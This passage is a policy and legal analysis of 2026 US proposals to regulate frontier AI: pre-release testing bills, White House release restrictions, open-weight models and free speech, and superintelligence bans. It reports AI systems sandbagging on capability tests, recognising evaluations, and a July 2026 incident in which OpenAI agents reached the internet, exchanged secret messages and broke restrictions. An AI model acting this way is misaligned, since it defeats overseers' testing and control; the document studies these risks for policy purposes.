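Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has written a similar idea into a bill. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) would require a provider to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before introducing it into commerce. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* identifies the bill as S. 5061. The bill has no computing threshold and covers any model that shows, or could be modified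 to show, high performance at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. A new board would decide how to test for such performance.

Senator Warner's office (2026) describes the bill as creating a "mandatory secure testing environment". Providers must give the NSA access, but the bill doesn't require the NSA to finish a test within the 21 days, and the resulting security guidance is voluntary. A provider that didn't give access would have seven days after a warning to withdraw the model and hand it over. After that it would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day, a tenth of the Hawley-Blumenthal minimum. The daily fine is oddly worded, because it runs while the model is available without the NSA's "voluntary security guidance". A provider that had broken the rule could therefore be fined until the NSA issued its guidance, even though the provider wouldn't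 have to follow it.

Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic published a framework that went further, along with *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Khan describes their plan as a testing regime modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. Testing would be compulsory, and the power to reverse a deployment matters because some dangers appear only after release.

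| Proposal | Developer's duty before release | Can the government refuse? | If the agency does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 (2024) | Run the official test, give notice and send results | Yes, after a review | Release may proceed |
| S. 2938 | Join the program and supply materials on request | Only for failure to cooperate | Release may proceed |
| Senate negotiators' proposal | Take reasonable care | Yes, with a challenge in court | Release may proceed, as reported |
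| OpenAI's framework | Submit the model to CAISI | No | Release may proceed after the deadline |
| S. 5061 | Give the NSA access at least 21 days ahead | No | Release may proceed after 21 days |

None of the five would keep a model off the market just because an agency had not got to it.

### What the White House has done without a statute

The executive branch has already held back models, less formally than any of these proposals would require. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2, 2026), directed agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under it, a developer could ask the government whether a model still in development was a "covered frontier model". The NSA director would decide, using classified tests of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The developer could then give the government access for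 up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, which the developer could help choose. The public would get the model after those partners, so its wait would be longer.

The order also states that its section on frontier models cannot be read as authorizing a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This leaves agencies' powers under other laws intact, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

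The result was the export control directive on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CSIS described it as blocking non-U.S. citizens, but NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026) reported that the directive forced Anthropic to pull both models entirely, amid warnings about their hacking abilities. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic had no quick way to check every user's citizenship, though neither establishes that this was the reason. Anthropic has since begun selling a later Fable model to the public.

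The likely legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department require a license before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. The department has long treated disclosing such technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. It's less clear that a company exports anything when a foreign customer asks its model a question, because the weights stay on the company's servers. Export law also gives the government no obvious authority over an American citizen using an American model in the United States. If the order did end access for everyone, it applied to people the statute probably doesn't cover.

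The White House asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small number of government-approved partners, according to CNN's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that officials were approving access one customer at a time. OpenAI complied, but it said publicly that government vetting should not become the industry's default and argued that holding back advanced tools leaves network defenders worse off, as NBC Palm Springs reported.

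A request has no legal force, and none of these accounts mentions a statute behind this one. But the government had just taken a competitor's best models off the market, so refusing would have been risky for OpenAI. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, refers readers to an analysis of the June order titled "AI Governance by Phone Call", a title that fits what followed fairly well. Romney's bill would have given a blocked company written reasons, a deadline, a second review and an appeal. A company that agrees to a request gets none of these and has no decision to challenge in court. Some developers might therefore prefer a statute, even if it let the government veto releases, to the present arrangement.

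### What "deploy" leaves out

All of these rules apply once a model goes to someone else. S. 5616 defines "deploy" as to release, sell or otherwise provide access to a model "outside the custody of the developer", including by open-source release, and S. 2938 uses nearly the same words. Warner's bill does not define its phrase, "introduces into interstate or foreign commerce", but food and drug law uses similar words for a product leaving its maker.

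The definition of deployment in S. 5616 and S. 2938 is ambiguous even about ordinary sales, in which the model stays on the developer's servers. If "outside the custody" describes the model, these sales are not deployment, and the bills miss nearly the whole industry. If the phrase describes who receives access, selling a subscription counts as deployment. The sponsors must have meant the second reading, and "provide access to any person other than the developer" would make that clear. That wording would also cover a developer that gives outside safety testers access to a model, as the current text may already do. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by exempting development and evaluation.

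A clearer definition of release more plainly excludes internal use. A developer could have its best model write software, design drugs or trade shares, and sell the results, without giving anyone outside the company access to the model. The model could still attack other people's computers. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups complained that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents involving unreleased models. They asked that models be examined before they are "deployed, both internally and externally", and that the government set the safety standards.

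Some of the bills regulate internal models in other ways. S. 2938's duty to participate applies to anyone who has taken steps to start a covered training run, and the fine applies to breaches of that duty as well as of the ban on release. The Energy Department could therefore demand the weights of a model that its developer never planned to sell, though it couldn't stop the developer from using the model. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the Great American AI Act draft would require developers' published safety frameworks to cover decisions about internal use. But a developer would have to publish a transparency report on a particular model only when it deployed that model.

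Adding "or uses internally" to the definition would block the testing that approval depends on, because a developer has to run a model to find out whether it is dangerous. A workable rule would have to separate testing in a closed environment from putting the model to work with access to the internet or the company's own code. Engineers move from one to the other gradually, and a regulator would need people inside the company to see when they had done so.

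### Whether a gatekeeper would decide well

The case for requiring approval before release depends on three claims: that a bad release does irreversible harm, that tests can reveal the danger beforehand, and that an official would judge the results better than the company that wants to sell the product.

The irreversibility argument is strongest for published weights. A developer that only sells access can withdraw the model, as Anthropic did in June. Withdrawal can't undo deaths or retrieve instructions the model has already given out, but it limits the damage to what happens before somebody notices. The risk also grows with the number of users, so irreversibility is a better argument for examining a model before it goes to millions of people than before it goes to a hundred vetted companies. This gives some support to the June order's early release to trusted partners.

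Testing is the weakest part of the case. Khan points out that evaluators have no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement, or even chemical, biological and cyber capabilities. Some of the difficulty will remain because testers can't ethically let novices try to build a biological weapon with a model's help. They use substitutes such as exam questions and harmless laboratory tasks, and disagree about what the scores mean.

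Models can also recognize tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked them which came from tests and which from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and a human comparison group scored 0.92. A model that can tell the difference may behave well only during tests, and a regulator would then approve it based on behavior that stops at release.

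A model may also hide what it can do. Meinke, Schoen and colleagues tested this in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024). They gave models a multiplication test and a document saying that any model scoring above 50% would be trained to remove the skill. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 99% of the questions correctly when it had a reason to do well, and 34% when a high score would lead to the skill being removed. The researchers deliberately created this incentive, and the models are now old. But requiring models to pass a test before release would create much the same incentive for every model that understood what the test was for.

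Further training can partly remedy the problem of models hiding abilities from testers. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. A little further training on good examples was often enough to restore the hidden ability, though models that hide an ability on their own might resist more. The method requires a tester who can retrain the model, which is a good reason for the requests for model weights in S. 2938 and Warner's bill. Romney's bill would have relied on tests run by the developer.

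An approval requirement can be worth having even if its tests are unreliable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 models in 100 are dangerous enough to block, and that testers catch 80% of those but wrongly block 10% of the harmless ones. They would stop 4 dangerous models and 9 or 10 harmless ones. Leaving aside the cost of the reviews, the requirement is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model does more than about 2.4 times the damage of wrongly blocking a harmless one. If models hid their abilities well enough to cut the detection rate to 40%, that threshold would rise to about 4.8. The damage from a pandemic could easily exceed either threshold. But the calculation assumes that everyone stays as careful as before. If customers relax because a model has passed a government test, the dangerous models that slip through may do more harm than they would have done without the test.

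How well officials would judge depends first on how many there are. Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories. If each submitted a model every two months, Romney's office would get 30 a year, and if every review took the full 90 days, about seven would be under way at any time. The bill authorized $50 million, regular staff, people on loan from other agencies, and up to 50 specialists hired outside normal civil service rules, or about seven specialists per review. That might be enough for five companies but not for 20. Khan estimates that the Great American AI Act draft implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, but thinks hiring would be a tighter limit than the budget because the companies would pay experts far more.

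An understaffed agency tends to rely on the company it regulates. The Federal Aviation Administration, which Anthropic uses as a model for AI regulation, let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and the agency then grounded the rest for 20 months. It needed the power to reverse its approval only because the approval had been a mistake.

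Delaying a model's release can also do harm. A model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, and OpenAI is right that defenders are worse off when they have to wait for it. The harm to them is smaller if hospitals and utilities get the model first, as the June order intends. A ninety-day review would cost a large developer some revenue, but a startup with one product might run out of money.

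Favoritism is harder to prevent by design, because a gatekeeper with broad discretion can do favors without announcing them. In June 2026 regulators reportedly considered GPT-5.6 about as capable as the Anthropic models they had just restricted. Anthropic withdrew its models after receiving an order, while OpenAI received a request and kept selling to approved customers. The difference may have been justified, for example because Anthropic's models were already on the market, but the government had published no standard for checking that. Approving customers one by one also let officials choose which companies could use the model before their competitors. Published criteria and written reasons would make such choices easier to challenge, at least where the evidence isn't classified. The tests that determine which models the June order covers are classified.

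## Published model weights and the free-speech objection

OpenAI could admit customers to GPT-5.6 one at a time, and Anthropic could turn its models off, because the models ran on the companies' own servers. Anthropic disabled its models for everyone in June because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). A developer that has published a model's weights can't turn off the copies others have downloaded.

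A developer that publishes a model's weights can't see who is using the model. The filters that screen requests and answers on a company's servers don't come with the weights. The model's training to refuse some requests does, but anyone with the file can train it away. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, put the cost of doing this to a recent Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing.

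The same report describes break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in the fall of 2026. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that relied on a model from DeepSeek. If the attacker ran its own copy of the model, DeepSeek could not have cut off access by closing an account.

### How the bills treat publication

S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, defines "deploy" to include releasing an open-source system. It therefore applies the same testing rule to publishing weights as to selling access, although a developer can later withdraw access but not published weights.

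The FRONTIER Act treats publishing a model's weights separately from selling access to the model. It lists releasing weights as a substantial modification, so a developer that already sells access to a model would need a new transparency report before or when it publishes the weights. The report must include the results of any catastrophic-risk assessment conducted under the developer's safety framework, but only large frontier developers must have a framework. A smaller frontier developer could publish its weights with a report that gave a contact address and the languages the model supports, and truthfully listed no risk assessments. The sponsors could fix this by requiring an assessment from anyone who publishes a frontier model's weights.

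### How far behind open models are

The value of restricting publication depends on what people can already download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on a common index of test scores. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A closed model had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which favors openness, estimated a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete.

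The lag seems to be longer for hacking. Barry, writing for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared cyber scores and found the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu, six to seven months behind. The House committees wrote that it was no longer safe to assume a six-month lead in cybersecurity. They cited an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which its developer had held back as too dangerous five months earlier. That five-month gap on one skill is close to the six or seven months on Barry's broader index, and the American developer competes with Zhipu. All these figures leave out unreleased models.

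If an American company published its best model today, attackers would probably get its abilities three to seven months sooner than if publication were banned. That delay would be worth having against cyberattacks, because defenders could use the closed model to find and patch flaws first. It would help less against a biological weapon, since vaccines and stockpiles can take years. The delay might also be longer than these figures, because the committees found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Publishing the weights would make that extraction unnecessary.

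Restricting the models that American companies actually publish would achieve much less. Anyone denied Ergo could download Kimi, which scores higher. Ergo might not be a frontier model under either bill. Raschka's model gallery lists it with 55 billion active parameters. By the rule of thumb, its first training run would have needed about 300 trillion tokens (10^26 ÷ (6 × 5.5 × 10^10)) to reach the threshold. That is ten times as many as in the earlier example, though reinforcement learning could make up some of the difference.

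In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued the first export controls on model weights. Companies would have needed a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, because controlling those would have achieved little. Since published weights were exempt, a company that couldn't get a license for one foreign customer could still have lawfully released the weights to the whole world. The department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to comply.

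The second exemption is still a good idea. Congress could restrict publication only for models more dangerous than any already available to download. The threshold would rise automatically whenever a foreign developer published something stronger. However, someone would have to rank models by danger, and the tests for that are poor.

### The case for openness

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) credit open weights with enabling breakthrough research and giving more people access to powerful tools. Outside researchers can examine an open model's internal workings and retrain it to bring out abilities that may be hidden, which they usually can't do with a model they can only use through a company's service. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone. Competitors can also build on it, which limits what the leading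 companies can charge. Mozilla put the best open model of September 2026 three points behind the leading closed model on a widely used index, at 60% of the price.

Mozilla's examples include a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. A Swiss public consortium has also released its model's weights, data and training code. These are good arguments against a general ban on open models, but the House and Senate bills would hardly affect such projects. The 2025 version of the Swiss model, Apertus, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which works out to about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, a sixteenth of the threshold. Models that fit on a phone are far smaller.

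The security argument is harder to settle. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for keeping a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely, and for looking to the firms that provide access to models. Looking to those firms is fairly practical for the largest open models. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, so even at one byte each it needs over a terabyte of memory, and most people would use it through a cloud company that could screen requests. A well-funded attacker could still rent the chips and run it privately.

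An August 2026 article in Tech Policy Press argued that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks like everyone else. That seems right for precautions a developer can take before releasing a model, such as removing dangerous material from the training data. But the developer can do little after release, so the same rules would still leave open models with fewer safeguards than closed ones.

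### Models from abroad

An American release ban would do little about Chinese models. Both bills could apply to a Chinese developer whose model Americans use, but an agency can't easily collect $1 million a day from a company with no American assets, and it couldn't remove the files from servers in other countries. American companies already use these models, and the House committees investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, for doing so. Under S. 2938, only a developer can "deploy" a system, so a website that only hosts a Chinese model probably isn't covered, but a company that substantially modifies one would be.

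The U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (S. 321, 2025), another Hawley bill, would restrict the models directly by banning the import of AI technology or intellectual property developed or produced in China, starting 180 days after enactment. Willful violators would face the criminal penalties in export law, which include up to 20 years in prison. The bill doesn't say whether a download is an import, though a ban on importing "intellectual property" makes little sense otherwise. Even if downloads count, the ban wouldn't cover copies already in the United States when it began, so companies could apparently keep running those and pass them on to each other.

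The definitions are broad enough to cover any technology or intellectual property that "could be used to contribute" to AI. Intellectual property includes copyrighted works, so a Chinese research paper on machine learning would seem to qualify. The bill would also ban exports of AI technology to China, with no stated exception for published material. If someone in Shanghai downloaded Ergo, Amazon might have made an illegal export. Although the bill is aimed at Chinese AI, it could therefore end the publication of American weights and leave the rest of the world to download Chinese ones. According to an analysis in Just Security, shutting down American open models by any route could have the same result. According to another, export controls would force developers to check who their users are, which they can't do if anyone can download the weights.

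Other proposals are narrower. Rep. Gabe Evans (2026), a Colorado Republican, is sponsoring the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which would have the Commerce Department promote American open models and publish assessments of the risks of leading foreign ones. It passed a House subcommittee on September 1. The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which a committee approved in April, targets foreign adversaries that extract the abilities of closed American models. It might slow the next Chinese model, but it wouldn't affect those already public. The House committees also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). That ban would be the easiest of these proposals to enforce, since the government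 can write it into contracts and audit the contractors, but it wouldn't stop a criminal from using a downloaded copy.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called sanctions "on the table," Lawfare reported in September. But by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List for copying American models, Zhou (2026) noted in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*. The list restricts what Americans may send to a company but doesn't stop them from downloading its models. Zhipu was already on the list for other reasons when it released the model that worried the committees.

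### Whether weights are speech

A developer that the government stopped from publishing its weights would probably sue under the First Amendment. Its argument would start with the idea that code can be speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program and needed a license under export rules to publish it. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with Bernstein, reasoning that cryptographers use source code (the version that programmers write and read) to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The panel declined to decide whether the same was true of object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs.

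The Ninth Circuit later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the case ended before the court could rule again. Rozenshtein (2024) points out in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the opinion therefore has no legal force, although courts still cite it. The Sixth Circuit's 2000 decision in *Junger v. Daley*, which also holds that the First Amendment protects source code, still stands.

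A *prior restraint* forbids speech in advance or requires permission for it. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. Under *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, a licensing system must at least require quick decisions and provide for prompt review by a judge. If weights were speech, S. 2938 would be hard to defend because it sets no deadline for the Energy Department's tests. Punishing a developer after publication would be easier to defend in court, but it would come too late to prevent copying.

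The objection holds only if weights express something. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, makes the fullest case that they do. A language model's weights encode a huge body of human writing, which people selected and arranged. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech is itself expressive, even when algorithms do the curating. Paradis adds that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer very differently from one trained on MSNBC's, so the weights carry a point of view. Weights can be expressive even though nobody can read them, just as the etchings on a CD can. On this view, a restriction must pass *strict scrutiny*, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule.

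Rozenshtein replies that people use weights to make a machine do something. Even a skilled engineer can't learn much from billions of numbers without running them or using heavy computational analysis, and developers don't publish them to be read. Weights don't count as speech just because they convey information about themselves. Rozenshtein cites the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who observed that a padlock is the best way to explain how that padlock works, and that by this standard everything would be speech. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also treats sharing weights as conduct.

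Paradis is right that the unreadability of model weights can't settle the free-speech question. The CD comparison is weaker, because a CD holds a particular song that somebody wanted people to hear, whereas a model writes whatever its user asks for. A threshold of 10^26 operations also applies equally to the Fox model and the MSNBC model. Courts would almost certainly strike down a law that banned only one of them.

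It is less clear that rules based on dangerous capabilities regulate function rather than speech. An official who blocks a model because it can explain how to make a nerve agent is, in a sense, objecting to words. The government would answer that it is worried about the nerve agent itself. The Supreme Court accepted a similar answer in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), when it upheld a ban on training terrorist groups even though the training consisted of speech.

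A court could also take a middle position, holding that publishing weights is partly expressive but that the law regulates the weights' function. The government would then need an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and a restriction no broader than necessary. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit used this approach to uphold an order against distributing a program that unlocked DVDs. If anyone can download a Chinese model such as Kimi, a developer can argue that banning a weaker American model restricts speech without protecting anyone.

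### What courts have decided

No appellate court has decided whether model weights are speech. The closest recent ruling concerns files for 3D-printing guns. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026), a unanimous Third Circuit panel ruled that the First Amendment can cover computer code, but not purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), a law journal note, reports that the court created a five-factor test for deciding whether code is covered. Defense Distributed lost because its complaint didn't show that its files were expressive.

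A developer would avoid that mistake by describing in its complaint how it chose the training data, what character it gave the model and what researchers learn from studying the weights. A judge applying the Third Circuit's test might find that enough to let the case continue.

The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April, and Defense Distributed has since asked the Supreme Court to take it. According to The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*, Defense Distributed argues in its petition that other appeals courts consider what code does only later in the analysis. The order matters because the government hardly has to justify its rule if a court finds at the outset that weights aren't speech, but must produce evidence that the restriction is necessary if the court considers what the code does only later.

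### Selling access, and being made to publish

A rule against selling access to a model doesn't stop a company from publishing code, so a company that keeps its weights private would have to argue instead that the model's answers are speech. Charging for them makes no difference, since the First Amendment also protects books that people sell. AEI, a Washington think tank, published an argument that many chatbot answers easily meet the Supreme Court's low threshold for protection, and noted that a case raising the question had settled without a definitive answer. Salib (2024) argues that outputs are not protected speech.

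Even if a model's answers aren't the company's speech, customers may have a right to receive them. Rozenshtein compares this to video games, whose sale the government can't ban just because nobody reads the object code. He argues for letting the government restrict weights partly because most people can use models through the cloud. That argument wouldn't support a law that also kept a model off the cloud, and such a law would block millions of harmless answers to prevent a few dangerous ones.

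Disclosure rules raise the opposite problem because they force a company to speak. xAI has challenged A.B. 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish information about their training data. Lawfare reports that the judge left the law in force for now but saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. The FRONTIER Act's transparency reports could face the same challenge. Reports limited to facts, such as which tests a developer ran and the results, would be easier to defend than reports that had to include its opinion of how dangerous its product is.

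## Banning or pausing the development of dangerous capabilities

Rules on release mostly leave a developer free to build a dangerous model and use it internally. Training limits apply earlier. The broadest one before Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate), which Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced on September 23, 2026.

### What the bill would forbid

Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill defines artificial superintelligence as a system that either exceeds "human cognitive performance" in most domains or tasks, or could devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or take away its power. The summary that Sanders and Casar released beforehand also covered systems that only matched people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

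The ban also covers systems well short of superintelligence. According to a critical November 2026 article in the libertarian magazine Reason, the bill would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The bill lists six, the first of which is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate the process of artificial intelligence research and development". Another is the ability to get around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. When they announced the bill, the sponsors also singled out the ability to subvert shutdown commands.

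The four prohibitions would apply to many people besides developers. "Deploy" includes internal use, which the release bills don't cover. "Possess" seems to cover anyone with a copy of the weights, so a graduate student who had downloaded a Chinese model with a listed trait could break the law without training anything, and an investor could break it by providing funding.

Separately, the bill would pause work on "advanced" systems, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as those trained with 10^25 operations or more. This is a tenth of the usual threshold and about half the amount used to train GPT-4. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before development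 and get final approval before public deployment.

The new department would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous capabilities. The provision for removal suggests that a company could train a forbidden ability out of a model instead of deleting the model. The ban on possession would then have to let the company keep the model while it removes the ability.

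Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, a term the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving a company or taking away its right to do business. The nuclear comparison fits the size of the danger, but S. 5493 names abilities, and someone has to find out whether a model has them, while nuclear law can name materials, such as plutonium and enriched uranium, that an inspector can measure.

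### A ban, a pause and a "skinny bill"

S. 5493 would permanently ban superintelligence, so even a developer that could prove its system was safe would need Congress to change the law. The bill also includes a pause, which would end without another vote.

In November 2026, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, which then does the same. Reason reports that Casar told the podcast *Machine Gods* the bill should be a priority in the new Congress and might win Republican support. The ban would last until people had better control of the situation, so it would be a pause with a vaguer end point than the one in S. 5493. Asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to S. 5493, but that bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

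Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has planned a similar but more detailed measure. According to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would create an agency to license the training and deployment of frontier models, and would place independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory. Employees who disabled safeguards, logging or kill switches would face criminal penalties.

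| Proposal | What it would stop | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| S. 5493, ban | Superintelligence, and systems with a precursor trait | A new act of Congress |
| S. 5493, pause | Work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more | A fully staffed department with clear rules |
| Casar's skinny bill | Recursive self-improvement | Better control of the situation |
| Khanna's planned bill | Recursive self-improvement, and models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls | Federal safeguards and an agency's approval |

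"Fully staffed" is a strange condition for ending the pause, because every government department has vacancies. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau got its first Senate-confirmed director three years after Congress created it. A president who disliked the new AI department could prolong the pause by declining to nominate a secretary, while one who disliked the pause could end it by declaring a department of forty people fully staffed. It would be clearer to end the pause when final rules took effect and set a deadline for Congress to vote on any extension.

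The length of a pause matters because other countries would not pause. If the best Chinese open models are three to seven months behind American models, an 18-month American pause could eliminate that lead. Chinese developers would probably slow down too, because they would have no new American models to copy, but nobody knows by how much.

Casar said that some people, including in the tech industry, object to a mandatory pause without an international agreement. He replied that relying on voluntary commitments, based on each company's own tolerance for risk, "is not how this works in any other industry." That is a fair answer to a company that wants to regulate itself, but it doesn't address China. The bill tries to address China by having the new department work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence everywhere. The prospects for such agreements looked poor that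 week. Roll Call reports that President Trump had just told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins." Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the safety group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but declined to endorse their ban. He wants an enforceable deal between Trump and President Xi Jinping.

### Why act before release

In July 2026 it emerged that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI had got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The office also says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all acknowledged that their AI hacked into other companies' systems. Most of the release bills wouldn't have covered the July incident because it involved internal use.

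The incident is good evidence that a model can do harm before anyone outside the company uses it. It is weaker evidence for banning the model's development, since OpenAI could have isolated the agents better and monitored them more closely. The incident supports a ban only if containment will keep failing as models improve. That is plausible, because a model that is better at hacking is also better at escaping. But better models can also help with monitoring, and it isn't obvious which effect will be larger.

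Some of the harm may also be permanent. If a model copied itself to rented servers under a false name, its developer might never find every copy. The developer can delete a model that stays on its own machines, but once engineers know that a certain way of training produces a dangerous ability, they or their competitors can reproduce it. This is an argument for stopping development before the discovery, even at a laboratory with perfect security.

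The most important argument for Casar's skinny bill is about speed. Most laws rely on Congress or an agency having time to react. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that they may not have that time once AI can do AI research. Soon after that point, developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Better software doesn't require a new factory, so progress could become too fast for society to adapt.

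Whether AI progress would keep accelerating depends on whether AI gets better at research faster than new discoveries get harder to make. Suppose the research an AI workforce can do grows in proportion to the efficiency of its software. If doubling the total research done so far more than doubles that efficiency, each round of improvement takes less time than the last. If efficiency less than doubles, each round takes longer, even with machines doing all the work. A shortage of chips for experiments could slow progress in either case.

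The best recent evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had access to Anthropic's internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

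This result is striking, but it concerns one company and tasks with clear goals. Deciding which research questions are worth asking is a different kind of work. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. And if the pace of progress doubled but then held steady, AI would have helped a great deal without setting off an explosion. Evidence for an explosion would be a pace that kept rising because each new model sped up work on the next.

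Anthropic made its own statement on November 10, in an amended filing for its planned sale of shares. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the company observes the speed-up or expects it. Anthropic said it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The filing is therefore partly a forecast, and it doesn't show that any existing model can improve itself without people. But it does show that a leading developer takes the possibility seriously enough to tell investors, who can sue over misleading statements.

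The two documents make a stronger case for acting early than for any particular ban. If a threshold depends on what a company expects, a regulator that waits for proof will act after the company has changed its plans. However, a forecast is a poor basis for a prison sentence.

Some people who build these systems would accept a definition that covers too many harmless models. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking personally, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). People who agree with him will worry much less about such a definition than people who put the chance at one in a thousand, who will care a lot about the medicines those models might have helped to find.

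### Whether today's models would already be illegal

On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, which its president, Greg Brockman, said might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). AGI generally means AI that equals human reasoning. Under the sponsors' original wording, which covered systems that "match or exceed" people, Brockman would have come close to admitting that the bill covered Astra. The introduced bill requires a system to exceed people, but this change helps OpenAI only a little.

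The bill doesn't specify which humans to use as the standard for "human cognitive performance." Current models can beat the average adult at tax law, organic chemistry and most programming languages, because the average adult knows very little about them. Far fewer models would qualify if the comparison were with the best expert in each field. The bill also needs a list of domains to define "most" of them. Models would compare better with people on a list drawn from university courses than on one drawn from a day's work in a kindergarten. The sponsors could fix both problems by naming the comparison group and having the new department publish the list.

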